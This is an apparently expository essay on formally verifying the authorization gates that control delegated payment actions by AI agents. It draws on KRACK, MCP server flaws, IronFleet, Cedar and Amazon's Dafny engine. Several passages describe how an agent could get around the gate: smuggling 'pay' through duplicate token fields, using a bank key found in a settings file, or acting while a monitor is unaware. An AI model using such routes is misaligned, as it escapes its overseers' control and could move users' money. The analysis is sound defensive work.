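Suppose P holds only "read" and signs a token for W that contains the scope field twice, first with "read" and then with "pay". JSON, the usual format, doesn't specify which one counts. If the attenuation check uses the first and the payment tool uses the last, W can pay. P's signature is genuine, since it covers the whole string, and the attenuation check compared the scopes correctly. Developers can prevent this by requiring a canonical form, which permits exactly one way to write each token, and rejecting everything else.

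Fonseca and colleagues found two bugs of this general kind. Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't mark those characters inside a client's data, so a client could send one request that was interpreted as several. A gate with this bug could approve a "read" and let through a "pay" hidden inside it. In Chapar, when a message was too large to send, a standard library kept the first part in a buffer and could attach it to a later message. This could produce a well-formed request that no client had made.

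### The Wi-Fi key that was installed twice

Protocol models usually treat cryptography as perfect, so the code around the keys gets little attention. The best-known example of what can go wrong there comes from WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. Its "4-way handshake" lets a device and an access point agree on a fresh key, and a separate protocol encrypts the data with that key. Researchers had proved both parts secure. In 2017, after the handshake had been in use for 14 years, Vanhoef and Piessens, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, broke the combination:

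1. The device receives the third message of the handshake, installs the key and replies with the fourth.
2. An attacker between the two blocks the fourth message.
3. The access point assumes that a message got lost and sends the third one again.
4. The device installs the same key a second time, which resets its packet counter to the start.

The key and the counter together determine a stream of bits, k, which the device combines with each message. After the reset, two different messages m₁ and m₂ go out with the same stream. Writing ⊕ for the bitwise combination, the attacker sees m₁ ⊕ k and m₂ ⊕ k, and can combine them:

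(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

The stream has cancelled out, so an attacker who knows or guesses one message can read the other.

Both proofs remained correct. The handshake kept the key secret, and the encryption was sound as long as no counter value occurred twice with the same key. But the handshake proof didn't model when a device installs the key, so nothing ruled out a second installation. The flaw was in the standard, not in careless programming, and some variant of the attack affected every implementation.

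A gate could make much the same mistake with a payment token that permits one call. If it resets the token's call count to zero whenever it receives the delegation message, a repeated message would let a used token permit another call, even though all the signatures are valid. Key handling can also fail more simply, as it did in the insurance prototype whose agents shared a single key.

### Settings, and ways around the gate

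A correct program can run with the wrong settings. If a bank leaves a test option on that accepts unsigned tokens, the code that checks signatures may never run, even if it is correct.

The survey of MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues suggests that such gaps are common, though it doesn't separate wrong settings from wrong code. Of the 119 servers they could fully test, 96.6% had a flaw in how they register new clients, and 39 had flaws in at least three of the study's four categories. Many problems arise because one login leads to another, as in the 81 servers that also log in to an outside service on the user's behalf. A model of a single OAuth login would miss two of the flaws this causes. Some servers require the agent's program to protect its login with a one-time secret but omit that protection from their own login to the outside service. Others send routing information through the second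 login without protecting it from changes, which can deliver the login code to the wrong place.

Some actions never reach the gate. Suppose P has a tool for running code and finds the bank's access key in a settings file. It can then call the bank directly, and the bank sends the money without any Pay step at the gate. Refinement therefore fails, but the proof will show this only if whoever wrote it included that route in the system. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also got around their controls.

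Khan and Syed (2026) assume in *Agent-ZTA* that every protected operation passes through the component that enforces decisions. One of their five security properties is that an operation happens only after that component has received permission for it. They note that this property depends on correct integration and is "not established by the set equations alone".

### When the standard changes

A refinement proof relates one version of the code to one version of the model. If a developer adds a payment-scheduling feature that calls the bank through a new code path, the old proof doesn't cover that path, even if the rest of the program is unchanged.

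MCP shows how quickly the specification behind a model can change. According to Zhou and colleagues, the November 2024 release had no mandatory authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1, and the June revision required servers to check that a token was meant for them. That November, the preferred way to register clients changed. A bank's server built to the March text could accept a token that U had issued for her calendar, and a model written from the same text might permit it, but under the June revision the same code broke a mandatory rule.

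Repairs are changes too, and they can be flawed. After the Wi-Fi attack, the standard gained an official countermeasure. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it by combining two features. The attacker lets the device install a newer group key, then uses a message meant for devices waking from sleep to make it reinstall the old one. They also found that some manufacturers' patches were flawed.

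### A correct gate with the wrong rule

Even if the code refines the model perfectly, the model may leave out an important requirement. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to execute each request exactly once. Its code did remove duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled that by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include exactly-once execution. That may be fair, but a bank that relied on verification alone could have paid the same bill twice.

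Chapar had a smaller error of the same type. An example program was supposed to check that a photo was visible whenever the post announcing it was. Instead, it checked for the post again, inside a branch that ran only when the post was there, so the check could never fail.

A gate can also enforce the right rule and still allow harm, as Muruaga's did in most of the direct-harm cases. Agent-ZTA is partly an attempt to narrow this gap. Khan and Syed separate the authority an agent received, D, from the authority it can use at time t, E(t). If a monitor reports that P may be compromised, the policy can stop W from paying while still letting it read, although W's own credentials haven't changed. They define E(t) as the intersection of D with whatever the current policy allows, so

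E(t) ⊆ D

follows at once, whatever the monitor reports. It is a safe result but a modest one. It guarantees that security reports never add authority, and says nothing about whether the reports are true.

Khan and Syed distinguish a decision that is correct given its inputs from one that is correct given what is actually happening. The two can differ when a compromise is missed, a report arrives late or a call is made outside the gate. They write that their analysis doesn't prove that the system detects compromised agents, prevents every malicious action, revokes access everywhere at once or stays available. It also doesn't show that fewer attacks would succeed in practice, and they haven't tested an implementation. The system refuses an operation by default when a required report is missing, so a broken monitor could stop legitimate work.

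### What is a checked design still worth?

Defenders of formal methods can still point out that Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified systems. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing total bug counts, since the unverified systems are much larger and do far more. Even so, the absence of protocol bugs is notable because protocol logic is notoriously difficult. The researchers' explanation is that an error in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a matching error that hides it.

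Design errors are also the hardest to fix. A mistake in one bank's gate needs one repair, but a mistake in MCP would be in thousands of servers run by people who may never update them. The Wi-Fi flaw required patches to devices from almost every manufacturer, and Vanhoef and Piessens concluded from their follow-up work that more formal modelling would help, for both the standard and its implementations. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, about the protocol that Verdi implements, argues that programmers who started without a formal specification would have produced many orders of magnitude more bugs. That is a guess, but Antithesis sells software testing and has little reason to exaggerate the value of formal specification. Antithesis also argues that the finished code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

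A proof attempt forces people to write those assumptions down, and then they can test them. Each entry in the last column of the Revoke table suggests a test: restarting a gate after a revocation, delaying the message, or letting gate A read an old replica. EMILIA's list of what its models leave out could also suggest tests. The list of assumptions to test may be short, since the code in which Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs typically came to a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. Their tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs, but they wrote those tests after finding the bugs. People also can't list an assumption they haven't noticed, and for 14 years nobody noticed the assumption that "the device installs each key only once".

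## How can running code be tied to a checked model?

The table lists several ways to compare a working gate with a checked model, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What it compares | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests generated from the model | The gate's answers with the model's | The generated cases |
| Trace validation | The gate's logs with the steps the model permits | The logged runs |
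| Differential testing | The gate with an executable model | The random inputs tried |
| Runtime monitor | Live events with a rule | Every event the monitor sees |
| Proof about the code | The code with a specification | Every run, on stated assumptions |

The order is rough because a monitor checks the system in real use, which no test does, but it may report a violation after the harm is done.

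### Tests generated from a model

TLC can write out every reachable state of a model, and a short program can turn those states into tests. With three calls, the model that checks the permission and pays in a single step has 17 reachable states, so trying each of the three payments in every state gives 51 tests. The model permits a payment only when the grant is live and the call is new, as in 12 of the tests. The gate has to refuse the payment in the other 39, which include payments before the delegation, payments after the revocation, and second attempts at a payment already made.

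*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) reports a success with this method at MongoDB, a database company. MongoDB's Realm Sync lets users edit data offline and merges their changes later. The company was rewriting the server in a second programming language, and both versions had to merge conflicting edits identically.

An engineer translated the merge rules for lists, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+. TLC then explored every case in which three clients each make one change to a list of three elements. This produced 4,913 tests, and the C++ code passed them all. The tests covered all 86 branches of the merge code. The 36 handwritten tests had covered 18, and a fuzzer covered 79 after about eight million runs. The project took one engineer a month.

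TLC also found that merging a swap of elements with a move never finished. The engineer had copied this bug into the model from the C++ code, and MongoDB dropped the swap operation. A model copied from code can contain the code's mistakes, and the generated tests will then pass. TLC detects such a mistake only if it breaks an invariant or stops the search.

Merging is a self-contained function, so a test only has to supply the inputs. Revocation also depends on the order of events on several machines, so a test has to force those events into a particular order. Davis and colleagues decided against generated tests for MongoDB's main database because forcing the order would have needed a lot of test code and changed the behaviour they wanted to test. Forcing the order is more practical for a single known run, as when Zheng and Zhang replay a counterexample from TLC against live software.

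### Which line of the log does the specification reject?

In trace validation, the code runs normally and writes a log, and TLC then checks whether the model permits what happened. Suppose the gate and the authorization server produce this log:

```
1  delegate  U -> P   pay
2  check     c1       allowed
3  revoke    U -> P   confirmed
4  execute   c1       paid
```

An engineer compares the log with the specification in which the gate waits for pending calls before it confirms a revocation. To do this, the engineer writes a second specification that reuses the first one's steps but permits each step only if it matches the current line of the log.

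| Line | Step | Does the specification permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delegate | Yes, and `grant` becomes "live" |
| 2 | Check(c1) | Yes, and c1 becomes "checked" |
| 3 | Revoke | No, because c1 is still "checked" |
| 4 | Execute(c1) | TLC doesn't get this far |

The log has no line for Ask, the step in which U requests the revocation, so the engineer can allow an unlogged Ask just before line 3. Revoke is still impossible at line 3 because a call is pending, and the specification allows Revoke only when none is. The check therefore fails at line 3, where the system confirmed the revocation too early, rather than at line 4, where the money moved.

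The result depends on which event each line records. If "revoke" recorded U's click instead of the confirmation, line 3 would match Ask, and the specification would accept the whole log. The original specification, which contains the race, accepts all four lines under either meaning. To find the problem, TLC would also have to check the invariant NoLateCall along the logged run, and it would then report a violation at line 4.

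A log rarely records every variable, so many detailed runs may fit it. If T is the set of runs that fit the log and S is the set that the specification permits, TLC looks for at least one run in both:

T ∩ S ≠ ∅

The less a log records, the easier it is to find a model behavior that matches it. If the log contained only line 4 and the engineer allowed any number of unlogged steps, the log would pass, because the model allows a payment after a delegation and a check.

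Even perfect logs cover only the runs that produced them. Trace validation shows that those runs satisfy the specification, while refinement requires every run the code can produce to satisfy it. The faulty gate will usually log the payment before the revocation, an order the specification permits. At the earlier estimate of about 1 in 720,000 per run, a thousand logged runs would have about a 0.14% chance of including the race.

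The result also depends on the tools being correct. For *OmniLink* (2026), a system for trace validation, these are TLC, a logging utility and the software that manages the logs. *OmniLink* doesn't require the model, the tested system or the log statements in that system's code to be correct, and it reports a failure if they are inconsistent with one another. An engineer then has to find out which is wrong. But if a payment takes a path with no log statement, there may be nothing to compare.

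### Why trace validation worked at Microsoft and failed at MongoDB

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is the software behind its Azure Confidential Ledger, a service for records that nobody should be able to alter. CCF copies the records across several servers using a modified version of the Raft protocol. In *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) describe how they tied CCF's C++ code to a TLA+ specification.

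The team added 15 log statements and adapted their test software in about a day. Getting most of the logs to match the specification then took about two engineer-months, much of it spent improving TLC and working out whether the code or the specification was wrong. A second specification, which describes what users of the service can observe, took about a week. The team also changed TLC to follow one possible run to its end before trying another, since a single match is enough. For one log, this reduced the checking time from about an hour to less than a second.

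The whole effort uncovered six serious bugs before they affected customers. Five could have violated a safety property, and one could have permanently stopped the system from making progress. The first came from 48 hours of model checking on a 128-core machine rather than from trace validation, and others came from combining methods. In one case, a log showed that the code could decrease a number that the specification left unchanged. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code, and TLC then found a run of 34 states in which a server wrongly treated data as safely stored. A 150-line test confirmed the bug in the real code.

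An existing test had already triggered another bug but passed because its assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation caught the bug because it compares every logged state with the specification. A test of the gate could miss a bug in the same way if it checked only the final balance and not when the payment happened. However, the version of CCF that customers use doesn't include the log statements, so trace validation covers only test runs.

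Davis and colleagues had tried the same method on MongoDB's main database and given up after ten weeks. Their 345-line specification described how servers learn which data is safely stored. They applied the method to only five of their 423 handwritten tests and to one randomized test. Only one of the five handwritten tests produced a log that passed.

The engineers had written the specification to explain and check the design, and it left out much of what the code did. For example, it allowed at most one leader at a time, although the real system can briefly have two. Making it more realistic increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes. Recording a consistent state was also difficult, because the logging code needed several locks and could deadlock the database if it took them in the wrong order. The randomized test produced a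 log of more than 2,600 events, but the log violated the specification after four steps because of a known bug, and the rest remained unchecked.

Davis and colleagues concluded that every additional specification would take nearly as much work as the first. The CCF team had a better experience, partly because it put work into TLC and already had test software that could control the order of events. A gate is also much smaller than a database. The gate's developers should probably choose the steps of the model and the log statements together, so that every important step in the model has a line in the log.

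### Differential testing: how Amazon built Cedar

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their answers. Here one program is the production code and the other is an executable model. The model takes longer to develop than a test, but it gives an expected answer for every input.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Cedar team used this approach for Amazon's policy language. Cedar's engine allows a request if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The team wrote a 1,673-line model in Lean and proved, for example, that the order of the policies never affects the decision. The production code has 15,693 lines of Rust, and parts of it, such as the part that reads policies, have no counterpart in Lean.

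Every day, a fuzzer generates millions of policies and requests and compares the Rust code's answers with the model's. Other tests check properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether a policy is still the same after the software writes it out and reads it back. The team published the bugs it found and some that its tests missed:

| How the bugs came to light | Number |
|---|---|
| Trying to prove properties of the Lean model | 4 |
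| Comparing Rust with Lean | 10 |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 |
| Listed as missed by both kinds of testing | 9 |

One bug appears in both the first and last rows. Cedar's validator, which checks policies for errors before use, could run forever on certain inputs. The tests were extremely unlikely to produce such an input. The team found the bug while writing a termination proof, which Lean requires for every function.

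A disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. In one case the Lean model incorrectly rejected a valid internet address. In another, one program measured the length of a text in bytes and the other in characters, and the team removed the feature because it would confuse users.

The missed bugs are more worrying for authorization. In one, the Rust code incorrectly implemented the `in` operation, which tests, among other things, whether a user belongs to a group. The random inputs never triggered this bug. Useful inputs are hard to generate because a random policy and a random request usually have nothing to do with each other. Even with a generator that matched them, 35.5% of the conditions were simply "true" or "false". A further generator reduced this to 9.7%.

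### Monitors in the running system

A runtime monitor compares events with a rule while the system is in use. To check that no action follows revocation, a monitor could keep a list of revoked delegations and compare the chain behind each payment with it. In the four-line log, it would raise an alarm at line 4, when the bank had already paid. The alarm could still be useful if the bank can reverse the payment. The bank could instead make each payment wait for the monitor's approval, but the monitor would then be a second gate with the same race between its check and the payment.

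*Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) describes two existing tools. Ellsberg raises an alert when a program sends a message inconsistent with its protocol's specification. Its users derive a second specification for the monitor from a TLA+ specification, and this extra step can introduce mistakes. The other tool checks in near real time whether the services of a network-control platform follow their formal specifications.

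Monitors can also test assumptions that a model check leaves unverified. *TraceFix* (2026) uses TLC to check how agents share locks and exchange messages, and lists, for each property, what the check doesn't guarantee at run time. For the gate, a monitor could report any server that hasn't confirmed a revocation within thirty seconds. It can't report a payment it doesn't observe, such as one that P makes with a stolen bank key, unless it also receives the bank's records.

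### Proving the code itself

Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes the specification next to the code. A method that narrows a delegated scope might look like this:

```
method Narrow(parent: set<string>, asked: set<string>)
  returns (child: set<string>)
  ensures child <= parent
{
  child := asked * parent;
}
```

For sets, `<=` means "is a subset of" and `*` means intersection. The `ensures` line states what must be true of the result, and Dafny uses an automatic solver to prove it for every possible input. If the programmer wrote `child := asked` instead, the proof would fail. But `child := {}` would pass, so the specification also needs a line requiring that W receives everything it asked for when P is entitled to pass it on.

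Developers can use Lean in much the same way, by writing the program in Lean and compiling it. Verus verifies Rust code. Disselkoen and colleagues considered both routes for Cedar and judged in 2024 that Verus and similar tools couldn't handle enough of Rust's standard library, and that few programmers knew Lean, which lacked many useful libraries.

*Formally verified cloud-scale authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon replaced its cloud's Java authorization engine with one written in Dafny and translated into Java. The engine authorizes requests for more than 200 services, which together call it over a billion times a second. The work took four years, and the new engine went into production in 2024. It is about three times as fast as the old one.

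The specification is simple and slow, and the implementation is fast. For each method, the team proved that the two always give the same answer. One method checks whether a text matches a pattern such as "photo-*.jpg". A direct implementation of the specification can take time that grows exponentially with the length of the text, while the fast version's time grows with the square of the length. The fast version has 220 lines, including 111 that exist only for the proof and that the compiler removes.

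| Part of the engine | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specification and proofs in Dafny | 11,570 |
| Assumptions about Java's libraries | 1,557 |
| Implementation in Dafny | 2,751 |
| Generated Java | 3,303 |

The proofs were hard to maintain. Most changes to the code or the tools broke at least one proof, even when the change was unrelated to it, and this delayed releases by up to 14 days. The team rewrote the most fragile proofs to leave less of the work to the solver. In the part that handles text, the proofs grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

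Chakarov and colleagues also had to check whether the specification described what the old engine did. They proved 52 statements about the specification, including that a rule denying a request overrides any rule allowing it. Early tests against the old engine found 13 differences. Later, they ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, without affecting the results, and found seven more. All seven came from errors or gaps in the specification. In one case, they had dropped milliseconds from dates to simplify the proofs, which could change a decision.

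The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests. In *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*, Rungta (2024) also mentions over a quadrillion tests. The agreement is strong evidence that customers would notice no change, but it doesn't show that the old engine's behaviour was always desirable.

The proof still relies on Dafny's verifier, the 1,557 lines of assumptions about Java's libraries, and the compiler that produces the Java code. The team wrote that compiler and found several bugs by testing it against Dafny's standard compilers. They also kept the generated Java readable so that people who don't know Dafny could review it.

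### One decision, with the policies already supplied

Cedar and Amazon's cloud engine both answer the same kind of question:

evaluate(policies, request) → allow or deny

The verified engine's answer depends only on the policies and data that the caller supplies. Suppose U revokes P's permission by deleting a policy, but a server still has a copy. The engine on that server will correctly apply the deleted policy and allow the payment. Chakarov and colleagues mention that policy changes in Amazon's cloud can take seconds to spread.

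The engine also doesn't control what happens after it returns a decision, so it can't prevent the revocation race. Of the actions in the TLA+ model, the engine would implement part of Check, and other programs would implement Delegate, Revoke and Execute. Those programs would have to ensure that P doesn't delegate more than it holds and that W's authority still traces back to U.

The proofs are still valuable for what they cover, because an error in the decision itself would let W pay even with fresh policies and no race. But a company that uses a verified policy engine can't conclude that its agents' delegations are safe.

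Dafny can also verify protocols that run on several machines. IronFleet, one of the systems in which Fonseca and colleagues found bugs, has machine-checked Dafny proofs of its distributed code. An agent protocol would need a similar proof for the code around the decision engine.

### Can language models write the specifications and proofs?

The language models tested so far are much better at writing valid TLA+ than correct TLA+. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, gave six of them descriptions of 100 systems and ran TLC on the results. Their paper, from July 2026, reports these scores for the three strongest:

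| Result | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed TLC | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Valid TLA+ | 89% | 63% | 87% |

The three open models passed at most 1% of the time. Many failures came from names that didn't match those in TLC's configuration file, and supplying those names raised the best score to 26%. Difficulty mattered more, since without the names the three strongest models together passed 25% of the time on basic specifications and 2% on harder ones.

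These language models date from 2025, and each had one attempt per system. Newer models that can run TLC and correct their mistakes would probably do better. Language models had similar difficulties in other benchmarks. *SysMoBench* (2025) asked them to describe eleven real systems, and they did well on a simple lock but poorly on an implementation of Raft. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) compared 30 language models and found that those specialised in programming did worse than general ones, apparently because they carried over patterns from ordinary programming languages.

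Automation looks more promising for finding bugs. *Specula* (2026), a system that automates specification and model checking for existing code, reports 249 bugs, all of which its developers reproduced in the code. They reported 89 of them to the affected projects, which have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. A reproduced bug is real even if the specification that led to it is poor. A run that finds no bugs is much less convincing, because the specification may omit the rule that the code breaks.

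A generated specification can pass for the wrong reason. For example, a language model might write the revocation model correctly except for one line in Execute:

```
Execute(c) == /\ call[c] = "checked"
              /\ call' = [call EXCEPT ![c] = "done"]
              /\ UNCHANGED <<grant, late>>
```

With one call, this version has seven reachable states, and TLC finds no violation of NoLateCall. The race is still there, but `late` stays empty because no step adds to it. Trace validation might also miss the mistake, since a gate would not normally log `late`. A reviewer could catch it by trying, and failing, to reproduce the known race with TLC.

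Bisharat and colleagues found many similar empty passes. Of the 30 specifications that passed TLC, nine never left their starting state and nine checked only that variables had values of the right type. The other 12, or 4% of the 300 attempts, checked some real behaviour.

They also report a stricter figure of 1.7%, but the test behind it is hard to interpret. It replaces each invariant with "true" and counts a specification as meaningful if TLC then reports a failure. An invariant that is always true can't fail, so a failure should occur only if the specification also uses the invariant somewhere else. A more informative test would remove a safeguard from the model and check whether TLC reports a violation of the invariant.

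Proofs need less human review than specifications because Dafny or Lean will reject a faulty proof, whoever wrote it. Reviewers can concentrate on the statement being proved and its assumptions. Benchmarks include DafnyBench, which asks language models for the hints that a Dafny proof needs, and VERINA, which concerns verifiable code in Lean. Neither shows whether a language model can connect a gate's code to a TLA+ model. Bisharat and colleagues acknowledge that refinement is also under-represented in their test set.

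The benchmark scores are success rates, so they give little indication of how long a usable specification would take to write. MongoDB's engineer spent about 40 hours writing the specification of the merge rules. A good automatic draft might save much of that time, though someone would still have to check it for omissions. For a proof like Amazon's, automatically repairing the proof when code changes break it might save more time than drafting it.

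### What a full result would contain

A full result for the protocol that lets P and W pay U's bills would start with a specification of all five requirements, including who may approve a payment and how many times an approval can be used. It would define when a revocation counts as complete and what the attacker can do. It would also include examples of permitted payments and deliberate errors that the checks catch, to show that the rules aren't trivially satisfied.

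The second part would be a machine-checked proof that the specification meets the requirements for any number of agents, permissions, delegations and calls. If U is supposed to get a confirmation eventually, the proof would also include explicit assumptions about which messages arrive and which servers recover.

The third part would be a refinement proof for the gate's code, covering how it reads tokens, checks the chain, stores revocations, makes payments and restarts after a crash. If several servers share these tasks, the proof would have to cover the servers together, and each new version of the code would need its proof rechecked before release.

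Finally, the developers would publish a list of everything the proofs take for granted:

- the proof checker, the solver and the compiler
- the cryptographic library and the secrecy of the keys
- the operating system, and the database's promise that a transaction is indivisible and survives a crash
- the largest error in any clock that the gate uses
- the directory that records which key belongs to which person
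- the network settings that stop agents from reaching the bank except through the gate

For each item, the list would include the version or setting in use, the person responsible, and how the developers test it, for example by cutting the power during a revocation or trying to call the bank directly from P's machine.
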